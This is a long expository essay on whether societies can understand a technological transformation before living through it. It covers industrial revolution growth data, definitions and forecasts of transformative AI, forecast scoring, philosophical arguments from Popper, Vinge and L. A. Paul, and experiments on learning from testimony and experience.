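# Whether people can comprehend a technological transformation without having lived through it

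## What it means to understand a transformation in advance

A technological transformation is a change in technology large enough to alter how most people in a society work and live. The usual example is the industrial revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century and replaced an economy based on muscle, wood and farmland with one based on coal, steam and factories. Some people hold that nobody can comprehend a change of that size without having lived through it. If they are right, even careful forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to society are unreliable. Others think that people can largely comprehend such a change beforehand from evidence and argument. Much of the disagreement is about what "comprehend" means.

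### A reader in 1780

Suppose that an educated Londoner in 1780 learns from a one-line note sent from the future that Britain's output will double every half-century. The note is roughly accurate. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives a growth rate of 1.31% a year between 1700 and 1870, which doubles output in about 53 years. The economic historian E. A. Wrigley, in an essay for the economics website VoxEU, treats growth at that pace or faster as the defining feature of the industrial revolution. Suppose also that the Londoner believes the note, although, as Wrigley points out, the leading economists of the time had respectable reasons for thinking that growth had to stop.

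The reader would still not know whether anyone would be better off. Output can double because each person produces more or because there are more people, and Britain's growth came mostly from population. Population grew by 0.84% a year over those 170 years and output per head by only 0.48%, a rate at which average income takes about 145 years to double. A reader who concluded from the note that his grandchildren would live twice as well as he did would have been badly wrong, even though the note was true.

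He also would not know how the growth would happen. According to Wrigley's VoxEU essay, coal supplied about 61% of the energy that England and Wales used in the 1750s. A century later it supplied 92% of a total eight times as large. A reader who tried to work out the future without that extra coal would have reached an absurd conclusion, because smelting iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have needed a forest covering the whole of Britain. He also could not have guessed from one number that industry's share of the labour force would rise from 34% in 1759 to 46% in 1841 (both figures are Broadberry's), let alone what a working day in one of the new mills would be like.

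### Three senses of comprehension

Understanding a transformation can mean three different things. *Prediction* is saying correctly what will happen and when. *Grasp of scale* is understanding how large a change is well enough to reason about it and act on it. *Knowing what it is like* is first-hand experience of living with the change. A person can have any one of these without the others.

Suppose the Londoner believes the note and then leases out a field near Manchester for 99 years at a fixed rent. His prediction is correct, but he has not grasped the size of the change, because the country around that field will be producing nearly four times as much by the time the lease ends.

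People can also understand fairly well how big a change would be without firmly predicting that it will come. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He worked through what such growth would require and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

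As for the third sense, a girl who went to work in a cotton mill in 1800 knew within a week what factory discipline felt like, but she had no idea how fast national output was growing. Historians reconstructed the rate only much later, and Broadberry can give it to two decimal places without having experienced that discipline.

Someone who fails to understand a transformation in one sense may still understand it in another, and the senses are easy to confuse. Perhaps no description can convey what life after a transformation is like, but people may still be able to say roughly when it will come or how many jobs it will affect. A forecaster with an excellent record on dates may also give poor advice, because he has never thought about what would follow if his forecasts were right.

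### Before, during and after

The phrase "until they have lived through it" is also ambiguous. Before a transformation, people have only theory, argument and earlier cases. During it, they experience only part of the change and don't know how it will end. Afterwards, people know how it ended, but most of them never experienced the change itself.

Living through the Industrial Revolution does not seem to have been enough for people in Britain to understand it. In Wrigley's account, the best-informed contemporaries missed what was happening around them, and Karl Marx's generation was the first to see the full implications. Historians still disagree about what the transformation consisted of. Broadberry, writing a century and a half after the period ended, argues that growth per head was not especially fast even during the period, and that Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy so rarely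 shrank. It is therefore unfair to expect a complete understanding from a forecaster. It is more useful to compare a forecaster's understanding with what people managed to understand during the change and after it.

### What "transformative AI" means

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced this definition in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which also used the agricultural revolution as a comparison. The definition is based only on the AI's effects, so it applies regardless of how the technology works or how closely it resembles a human mind. A system that could do most jobs would not qualify if nobody used it.

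Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. They have heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars. His evidence that people misunderstand the definition is his organisation's experience, not a survey, but they seem to know the words without grasping the scale. The definition itself may also be unclear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution would be, even given examples of the kind of AI that might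 cause one.

One solution is to define the threshold as a rate of economic growth. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product, the world economy's total output, grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson reserves the term "explosive growth" for growth above 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) counts a year only if output exceeds 130% of the highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not qualify.

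According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) instead uses growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that go into it), and sets the threshold at three to five times the historical average or more. That looks like a lower bar than Cotra's.

Cotra's numerical definition requires much faster growth than the industrial revolution produced. British output grew about ninefold between 1700 and 1870, and its growth rate in the first half of the nineteenth century was 2.08% a year. At 30% a year, ninefold growth would take less than nine years, and at 20% about twelve. So AI could change society as much as steam did, over a century or so, and meet the verbal definition without coming near the numerical one. Cotra's probability of about 50% for transformative AI by 2050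 refers to the numerical definition.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of effect

A *capability forecast* is about what a technology will be able to do, while an *effect forecast* is about how it will affect work, institutions or daily life. "Steam engines will drive spinning machines" is a capability forecast, and "nearly half the labour force will be in industry by 1841" is an effect forecast.

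*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is attached to an AI developer, uses a model to work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the economy. The assumptions cover which tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how far it replaces workers instead of assisting them. From these, the model calculates paths for GDP, wages and unemployment up to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows at 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, GDP ends up 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI.

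A forecaster who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do can still be wrong about its economic effects, because they depend partly on things that have little to do with AI. For example, if firms are slow to cut wages, a fall in demand for cognitive workers leads to job losses more than to lower pay. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a related point from the economist Ben Jones's work, that even with unlimited machine intelligence, innovation would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt the results.

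Korinek and colleagues present their work as scenarios and attach no probabilities to them. This is honest, but it means that nobody will be able to judge in 2030 how well they forecast, since that requires a forecaster to commit to a number.

### Where the numbers come from, and how to score them

Forecasters often start by asking how often similar things have happened before. The *reference class* is the set of past cases they group the new one with, and the *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that set. If it rained on 3 of the last 10 comparable days, the base rate of rain is 30%.

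The difficulty in forecasting economic growth is choosing the reference class. Davidson sets out two candidates. Income per head in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and a forecaster who looks at that period will expect more of the same. But over the last 10,000 years, the growth of world output has sped up. In the data Davidson uses, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so extending the pattern gives 30% within decades. The same history therefore contains no case of 30% annual growth but two tenfold increases in the growth rate.

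Davidson gives the recent period more weight for the near future, because its data are better, and the long series more weight over longer horizons. The choice of period probably affects experts' forecasts too. In a survey he discusses, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, but the organisers had shown them growth data only for 1900–2000. He thinks the longer series might have changed their answers. But *Explosive growth from AI automation* warns that predictions of explosive growth use economic models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

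Once a forecaster has stated a probability, the Brier score gives a way to mark it. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts, and the version in common use is

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t-o_t)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_t$ is the stated probability, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

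Imagine a sceptic in 1780 who gives a 20% chance that British output will at least double by 1830. On Broadberry's growth rates it did, so the score is $(0.2-1)^2=0.64$. Had output failed to double, the score would have been $(0.2-0)^2=0.04$. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, so on this question the sceptic did worse than a shrug. (The original formula in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also counts the error on "it will not happen". That doubles the sceptic's score to 1.28, on a scale from 0 to 2, so it is worth checking which version an author uses.)

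One bad score proves little, though. Suppose the sceptic makes five such forecasts at 20% and one of the five events happens. His average score is $(0.64+4\times0.04)/5=0.16$. He would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% each time, and 0.20 by answering 0% each time. He does best by stating the frequency at which the events occur. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called *calibration*.

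A forecaster can be well calibrated without insight into what will happen. In Brier's example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19. There have also been too few technological transformations to calibrate anybody on, so forecasters have to build their record on smaller questions, and it is uncertain whether the skill carries over to large ones.

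### Why the question matters for AI

Forbes (2026) reported in July on a statement, organised by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and others, that AI could bring a larger change than the industrial revolution in much less time, and that economists and policymakers must act now to understand it. The same three economists had asked participants in a September 2025 conference to assume that transformative AI exists and think through the implications for their fields. That exercise makes sense only if people can use evidence and argument to understand something about a transformation before it happens.

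Others doubt that people can understand a transformation in advance. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that people cannot foresee what happens once machines are more intelligent than they are, and the economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), judged most people psychologically unable to imagine living through such a period. If people cannot predict what will happen, detailed plans made now are mostly wasted effort and governments would do better to stay flexible, but much of the planning can go ahead if people are only unable to imagine what living through the change will be like.

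## Philosophical arguments that experience is necessary

Philosophers have given two main reasons for doubting that people can understand a transformation before it happens. The first is that a transformation depends on discoveries, which nobody can predict exactly without already having made them. The second is that some knowledge, such as what a colour looks like, comes only from experience. This mainly limits people's ability to know what living through the transformation would be like, although the philosopher L. A. Paul thinks it also undermines the usual way of making decisions.

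### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against the idea that history follows laws from which a social scientist can work out the future. Its preface contains a short argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
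3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to dispute for technology. The second needs a defence, because people seem to predict scientific progress fairly often. Popper argues that anyone who worked out today exactly what they would discover next year would have discovered it today, and that the same applies to a computer. He still allows predictions of what will happen in society under stated conditions, such as an economist's prediction that a shortage will follow if a government caps a price. He argues only against forecasting history in so far as new knowledge affects it. But new knowledge affects nearly everything about a technological transformation, so this exception doesn't help much in forecasting one.

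Popper also argued that a law of history can't be tested, because scientists test laws on new cases and human history is a single process that has happened once. In a passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street, he points out that watching one caterpillar carefully won't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. That is true of an observer who has never seen another caterpillar. Whether the industrial revolution can serve as an earlier case of a new technological transformation depends on how similar the two are, which logic alone can't settle.

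Alasdair MacIntyre turned the argument about discovery into a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one of them predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. The argument behind the story is:

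1. To predict an invention, a person has to say what it is.
2. If the invention consists of a radically new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it.
3. So nobody can predict such an invention before somebody makes it.

The word "radically" excludes a faster ship or a cheaper lamp from the argument, because people already have the concepts to describe those.

MacIntyre had argued more broadly in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically are bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, replied that if this were right, there could never be any social science. MacIntyre could accept that consequence, so the reply doesn't refute him by itself. But in *After Virtue* he also lists things about social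 life that people can predict. He says, for example, that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely, which is a vague forecast about the growth of knowledge.

Some people apply these arguments directly to AI. The physicist David Deutsch holds that science cannot predict anything that new ideas will affect and, according to *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, that assigning probabilities to such things is a mistake. A forum post, *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments*, draws on Popper and Deutsch to reject *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It calls any attempt to specify the course of technological advance prophecy, and says that the impossibility is logical, not practical. But it later forecasts that AI systems will keep improving, will automate narrow cognitive tasks and will not cause long-term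 unemployment. Popper's argument would rule out these forecasts too if it ruled out the scenario.

### Vinge's wall

Popper and MacIntyre wrote about discoveries made by people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the difficulty becomes much worse once machines make the discoveries. He used "singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than that of humans, after which "our models must be discarded". He thought writers of technically serious science fiction had noticed the problem first, because their job was to extrapolate in detail and they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

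Vinge's essay does not set out its reasoning in steps, but the argument seems to be roughly this. To predict in detail what someone will do, a forecaster has to be able to follow their reasoning. People cannot follow the reasoning of something far more intelligent than they are, and not only because it thinks faster. (Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.) After the singularity, such minds will cause most changes, so people can't predict in detail what will happen.

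Vinge nevertheless made predictions. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Before then, he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. He also described life afterward, when minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows and might copy and merge parts of themselves. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea on an email list, Vinge reduced it to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technology kept advancing for another few years, and that progress once it existed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He said he enjoyed speculating about the result, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and then ranked several scenarios by likelihood.

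"Less understandable" is a much weaker claim than "unknowable" and easier to defend, but a forecaster can learn very little from it. The economist Robin Hanson complained in the same debate that Vinge now seemed to mean only that there would be big changes once superhuman minds existed.

### Experience that no longer helps, and concepts nobody has

In *Futures Past* (1979), the historian Reinhart Koselleck distinguishes a society's "space of experience" (what its members remember or have inherited from earlier generations) from its "horizon of expectation" (what they think is coming). In the peasant societies of early modern Europe, the two nearly matched. A farmer expected his son's life to resemble his own, and it usually did. From the late eighteenth century onwards, people came to expect a future unlike anything in the past, and experience became a poorer guide to it. Koselleck treats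 this gap between experience and expectation as a defining feature of modern times.

If Koselleck is right, experience is the wrong basis for forecasting a transformation, even for people who have already lived through one. A Manchester cotton spinner who had seen steam power arrive had no obvious advantage in foreseeing what electricity would do. Koselleck still thought forecasting was possible. The same book has an essay on Lorenz von Stein, a German political thinker whose 1852 analysis of Prussia's constitutional problem Koselleck admired as a forecast, because Stein reasoned from underlying social conditions and didn't try to predict individual events.

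A society can also lack the concept it needs to form any expectation at all. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, the intellectual historian Tom Moynihan argues that until about the eighteenth century almost nobody could conceive of human extinction in the modern sense. He mainly blames the principle of plenitude, the assumption that whatever can happen does happen, over and over again, so that humanity would return if it ever disappeared. He doesn't blame a lack of intelligence, and he considers religion only part of the reason, since ancient materialists had the same difficulty. Aristotle reasoned that if a species could vanish forever, it would already have done so. Lucretius, a Roman poet who believed the world would one day fall apart, still wrote that there could be no last member of a dying kind.

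A medieval writer who described the Last Judgement in detail was imagining the end of the world, but not extinction. Moynihan argues that an apocalypse completes the moral order by separating good souls from bad ones, whereas after extinction the universe carries on with nobody in it to care.

A Stone Age forecaster who can't describe a wheel might still predict that people will find easier ways to move heavy loads. Forecasting permanent extinction is harder for someone who believes that humanity will always return, because that person can't ask how likely it is. People today also have no way of listing the concepts they lack.

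But Moynihan's history is a problem for the claim that only experience can teach. Nobody has lived through human extinction, yet people acquired the concept from evidence and argument. Geologists learned that the Earth had existed for a very long time without intelligent life. Astronomers found a gap between Mars and Jupiter that for a while seemed to have been left by a ruined planet, which disturbed the philosopher William Godwin because he believed God left no region of matter unpopulated. Studying this history made Moynihan more optimistic about intellectual progress, though he allows that there may be far more ideas than anyone can now imagine. His evidence comes from surviving texts, mostly Western ones. He says that a detailed discussion of humanity's long-term future from 300 BC would count heavily against his account.

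### What a forecaster can still say

The arguments from new knowledge are strongest against claims to know how a future invention will work. A forecaster who doesn't know this can still make predictions about what the invention will do, whether and when it will arrive, and some of its effects.

MacIntyre's first premise, that predicting an invention means saying what it is, holds only if "saying what it is" means giving the design. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. Nobody at the time could have described the sea watch that John Harrison finished in 1759, but the people who wrote the law knew what the invention had to do and why it would matter to shipping.

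The mathematician I. J. Good did the same for AI in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and said nothing about how it would work. The definition still makes sense sixty years later. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. So Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments leave room for capability forecasts, though those forecasts can still be wrong.

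Vinge's argument faces a similar reply, and chess is the usual example. Suppose that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays an ordinary club player. A spectator who could predict each of Kasparov's moves would have to be about as good as Kasparov. But almost any spectator can predict that he will win. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, even gives a number. If $d$ is the stronger player's lead in rating points, his expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

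$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 2800 has an 800-point lead over one rated 2000, which gives an expected score of $E=1/(1+0.01)$, or about 0.99. A spectator can be nearly certain of the result without knowing which moves will lead to it. The first step of Vinge's argument therefore holds for moves but not for outcomes.

The chess forecast works because the spectator knows that Kasparov is trying to win, the rules stay fixed, and the ratings summarise a long record of earlier games. A forecaster thinking about superhuman AI may have none of these advantages. People might not know the system's goal, several systems might have different goals, and there are no past results between superhuman machines and human societies from which to calculate a rating. The chess example shows that a forecaster can predict some of what a more capable mind will bring about without understanding it,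 but not that anyone currently knows enough to do this for superhuman AI.

Hal Finney made a humbler version of the point in the debate among Finney and colleagues. People sometimes say that humans would understand a superhuman mind about as well as an insect understands a human. But a butterfly flies away from large animals, humans included, and some of those humans do want to catch it. Its instincts amount to a crude model of human behaviour that is right about one thing that matters to the butterfly. Finney thought that people might likewise draw simple conclusions about superhuman minds. (Evolution gave butterflies their instincts over a very large number of encounters with predators, however, and people would be starting without any.)

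A forecaster who claims to know the outcome without knowing the process also needs a good reason for confidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Vinge wrote in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than the technical process that would produce it, and that the process was "not important". Vinge was predicting a win without predicting the moves, as a chess spectator might, but the spectator has thousands of games as evidence, while he had mainly a trend in computer hardware. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who makes a similar forecast on the condition that current trends in technology continue and superintelligence turns out to be feasible. Bostrom thinks both conditions are likely but not guaranteed, and stating them lets critics dispute each one.

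A technology's effects on society are harder to forecast than its capabilities, because the effects depend partly on later inventions, including ones that other people make in response to it. Popper's second premise therefore applies again at every step. In the earlier example, the Londoner in 1780 could not have learned anything about coal or factory work from a true statement about the growth of output. A forecast of a total can be accurate even if the forecaster knows little about its components, but a forecast of daily life, which is the kind people usually want, requires more of that knowledge.

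### Mary and the vampires

The second family of arguments begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything physics can teach about colour and has read what other people say about seeing red. Most people feel that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what red looks like.

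Jackson used the case to argue that not all facts are physical facts. For forecasting, that conclusion matters less than Mary's ability, before she left the room, to predict which objects people would call red, under which lights and how quickly. The thought experiment works only because she predicts perfectly and still lacks something. If it supports the claim that people can't know what life after a transformation is like, it also suggests that they could still forecast it very well. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, go further and say that Mary gains no new information when she sees red, only the ability to recognise and imagine the colour.

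Paul is concerned with decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience is transformative in her sense if it teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes what they care about. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches a person something new but probably doesn't change what they care about. Paul's main example of an experience that does both is becoming a parent. She opens her book on the subject with another example, in which the reader has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires are delighted, but they can't explain what it is like, and their tastes have changed so much that their delight is hard to interpret.

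In the standard theory of rational choice, a person works out the expected value of each option and picks the highest. For an option $A$ with $n$ possible outcomes,

$$EV(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $v_i$ is its value to the person choosing. The encyclopedia's example is a $100 bet on a football team with a 50% chance of winning, which pays $105 if the team wins. The expected value is $0.5\times105+0.5\times(-100)=2.50$ dollars, so taking the bet is slightly better than not betting.

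Now suppose that a vampire's life can turn out well or badly:

$$EV(\text{become a vampire})=p\,v_{\text{good}}+(1-p)\,v_{\text{bad}}$$

Paul's objection is about the two $v$ terms, whereas forecasters normally worry about $p$. The value of a life to the person who lives it depends heavily on what it is like, and no human knows what being a vampire is like, so a human cannot assign that life a value. A different decision rule doesn't help, because even someone who always picks the option with the best worst case has to know how bad the worst case is. If Paul is right, a person cannot use the standard rules to decide whether to become a vampire or a parent, and she thinks many of the most important choices in life have this form.

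### Testimony, and Pettigrew's reply

Several philosophers argue that people know more in advance than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman says that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence about parenthood. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that a childless person may already be thoroughly familiar with losing sleep and money, as new parents do. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination can build up gradually from the experience of babysitting to imagining parenthood. Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough relevant experience has already had the transformative part, so parenthood would no longer be transformative for them. This reply protects Paul's view, but it means that nobody can call an experience transformative for a person without knowing what that person has already been through. None of the three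 objections works very well for a person about to gain a new sense, who has little relevant experience to build on.

Another response to the problem appeals to testimony. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. Looking seems sensible, so a person can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Paul accepts that people sometimes choose this way, but she objects that a prospective parent who relies only on other people's reports is not choosing based on what parenthood would be like for them, which she thinks an authentic choice requires. The disagreement is therefore partly about what makes a decision one's own, which has little to do with forecasting.

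The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a difficulty about testimony that matters to forecasters. Suppose that half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one, or hasn't decided, doesn't know that their own chance is 50%, because they may belong to a different reference class. People facing a transformative experience often can't tell which class they are in, because they don't know which of their characteristics will matter.

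For anyone who works with probabilities, the most useful reply to Paul is Richard Pettigrew's proposal to treat future values as one more uncertainty. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 95% of new parents would rather be childless again and 5% would not. Someone considering having a child can then assume a 95% chance of coming to prefer being childless and a 5% chance of not.

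Some invented values show how the calculation goes. Let a childless life be worth 10, a parent's life with regret 2, and a parent's life without regret 30. Then

$$EV(\text{child})=0.95\times2+0.05\times30=3.4$$

which is well below 10. If the proportions were the other way round, with only 5% regretting it, the result would be $0.05\times2+0.95\times30=28.6$, well above 10. The two options are equal when about 29% of parents are glad. A person who knows only that the share is well above 29% can make the choice on these values, and doesn't need to know what being a parent is like.

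Pettigrew also has to decide whose values count, since the person making the choice and the parent they will become may disagree. He takes a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose there are only two selves, and the present self values parenthood at 4 while the future self's expected value is 28.6. With a weight of $w$ on the present self, the value of parenthood is $4w+28.6(1-w)$, which is more than 10 if $w$ is below about 0.76. The theory does not fix the weight, so two people who agree on all the facts could still reasonably choose differently.

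Paul has two objections. The first is that Pettigrew's reply treats a future self as a third party whose preferences go into a vote, when the difficulty was that the future self is supposed to be oneself. The second is that the sums assume the future parent's 30 is in the same units as the present person's 10. If the parent's units are really a third of the size, 28.6 becomes about 9.5 and the answer changes from yes to no. Pettigrew has a method for matching the scales, but whether such comparisons succeed is still an open question. His reply gives numbers where Paul said there could be none, but the conclusion can depend on a conversion rate that nobody knows how to measure.

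### From one person's choice to a forecast for a society

Paul's argument is about a person who has to make a choice, which a forecaster doesn't have to do. Her argument concerns the values $v$ in the expected-value formula, while the forecaster supplies the probabilities $p$. A childless demographer can forecast next year's births very well. The economic model of Korinek and colleagues calculates unemployment in 2030 from assumptions about tasks and adoption, and the calculation doesn't require knowing how it will feel to lose a job to a machine.

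That defence is sound but incomplete, because the $v$ terms are still needed in at least two cases. First, many effects depend on what people will want. If AI doubles incomes, how many hours people work will depend on how much they then value free time, which the change itself may alter. Second, a government deciding whether to speed up or slow down a technology needs values as well as probabilities.

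A government is also less able than a prospective parent to use Pettigrew's method. His proportions come from people who have already gone through the experience, and billions of people have become parents. Only a limited number of societies have industrialised, and they did so in different centuries and often by copying one another. No society has been transformed by AI. Somebody could still guess at the proportions, but the reference class would have no members, and Moss's problem would apply in full.

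The strongest case for extending Paul's argument comes from research on what the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others call techno-moral change, in which technology changes moral values. They start from the observation that people usually judge a future technology by present-day morality, as if morality itself would not change. *Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs* (Hopster et al., 2022) examines technology's role in moral revolutions. The contraceptive pill, for example, made it much easier to separate sex from reproduction, and in the decades after its introduction many people changed their minds about sex outside marriage. A forecaster in 1955 might have predicted the pill's effect on birth rates roughly correctly, but judged its moral effects by standards that many of those affected would later reject.

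In other cases the concepts change. Before mechanical ventilators, doctors could treat death as the permanent end of breathing and heartbeat. Ventilators kept some patients' hearts beating after their brains had permanently stopped working, and it was not clear under the old test whether these patients were alive. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new criterion, now known as brain death. Someone who tried in 1940 to forecast the number of deaths in intensive care would have been counting something slightly different from what a hospital counts today.

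In *A Response to MacIntyre*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1972) argued that many human events are unpredictable because the way people interpret themselves is part of what makes the events what they are. The nature of a marriage or a retirement depends partly on how people understand it, whereas an eclipse is the same event whatever anyone thinks of it. If a technology changes how people understand marriage or retirement, the forecaster's categories may no longer fit. This connects the two families of arguments, because both involve new concepts, such as the wheel in engineering and brain death in ethics and law.

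So Paul's argument does extend to societies, though not to every kind of forecast. It has little force against forecasts of output, prices or what machines can do, because people can measure those before and after a change in values. It has more force against forecasts of behaviour that depends on values, and most against claims about whether people will be better off, since the people who make the forecast and the people who live with the result may not agree on what "better" means. Derek Parfit describes a similar disagreement within one life. A young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The young man would not consider it a good outcome to be a rich and contented landowner forty years later.

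Even here, though, it is not obvious that living through the change supplies the missing knowledge. The doctors who first saw patients on ventilators still lacked the concept. Their experience mainly supplied the problem, and they and others worked out the concept over years of argument. Researchers who study techno-moral change don't treat it as unforeseeable either. *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, 2009) explores how a pill against obesity might change moral views. In related work, the same researchers proposed describing current moral views and practices around a technology, using recurring patterns from past controversies to generate the arguments people are likely to have, and then judging which of those arguments might plausibly win. The resulting scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts, but a person who has read them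 is less likely to assume that the morality of 2060 will be the same as today's.

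## Experiments on learning from description and from experience

The dispute between Paul and Pettigrew is partly about how much a person can learn from other people's reports. Psychologists and economists have measured this in situations much smaller than becoming a parent, such as a five-minute date or a gamble for a few cents. Their results don't fully support either view of technological transformations. People are often bad at imagining an experience in advance, but they can also draw the wrong lesson after having it.

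### Asking someone who has been there

People can predict whether they will enjoy something by studying a description of it or by asking someone who has done it. Gilbert and three colleagues compared the two methods in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes their two experiments.

In the first, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment, and the researchers then gave her the information she had not yet seen, so that everyone went into the date knowing the same things. The predictions based on another woman's report were only half as far from the women's later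 ratings as those based on the photograph and profile. (The paper's abstract gives the sample as 25, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men had no report to use.)

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly show which of three personality types they belonged to. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The others learned only how one earlier student had felt after getting the least flattering type. The researchers then told everybody that they were that type. Students who knew only the earlier student's reaction made prediction errors 63% smaller than those who had read the descriptions.

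Most people don't believe this works. After their dates, 75% of the women thought the photograph and profile would have given the better prediction, and 84% would have preferred to use them for a future date. Each woman had made only one kind of prediction, so taking part had not shown her which was better.

A woman who hears that someone else had a good time still doesn't know what the date will be like, but she can predict fairly well how much she will enjoy it. This supports the philosophers who think a person can know the value of an experience from testimony alone. But someone has to have the experience first, and in both studies that person was another student. No one has yet lived in a society transformed by AI. Early adopters of a technology are the nearest substitute, but they differ from later ones, and they use it while most people around them don't.

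### Risks that people read about and risks that they meet

People can also learn the size of a risk from reports and descriptions. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) examined whether people treat a risk they have read about the same way as one they have experienced.

One hundred students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, made choices between two gambles. Half read descriptions, such as "an 80% chance of winning 4 points" and "3 points for sure". The other half saw two buttons and had no information about either gamble. Each press of a button showed one outcome drawn at random from that gamble, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which one to play for money. Each point was worth 2 cents. Each student faced three of six choices, so 25 students in each group made each choice.

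| Option with the higher expected value | Other option | Chose the first after reading | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

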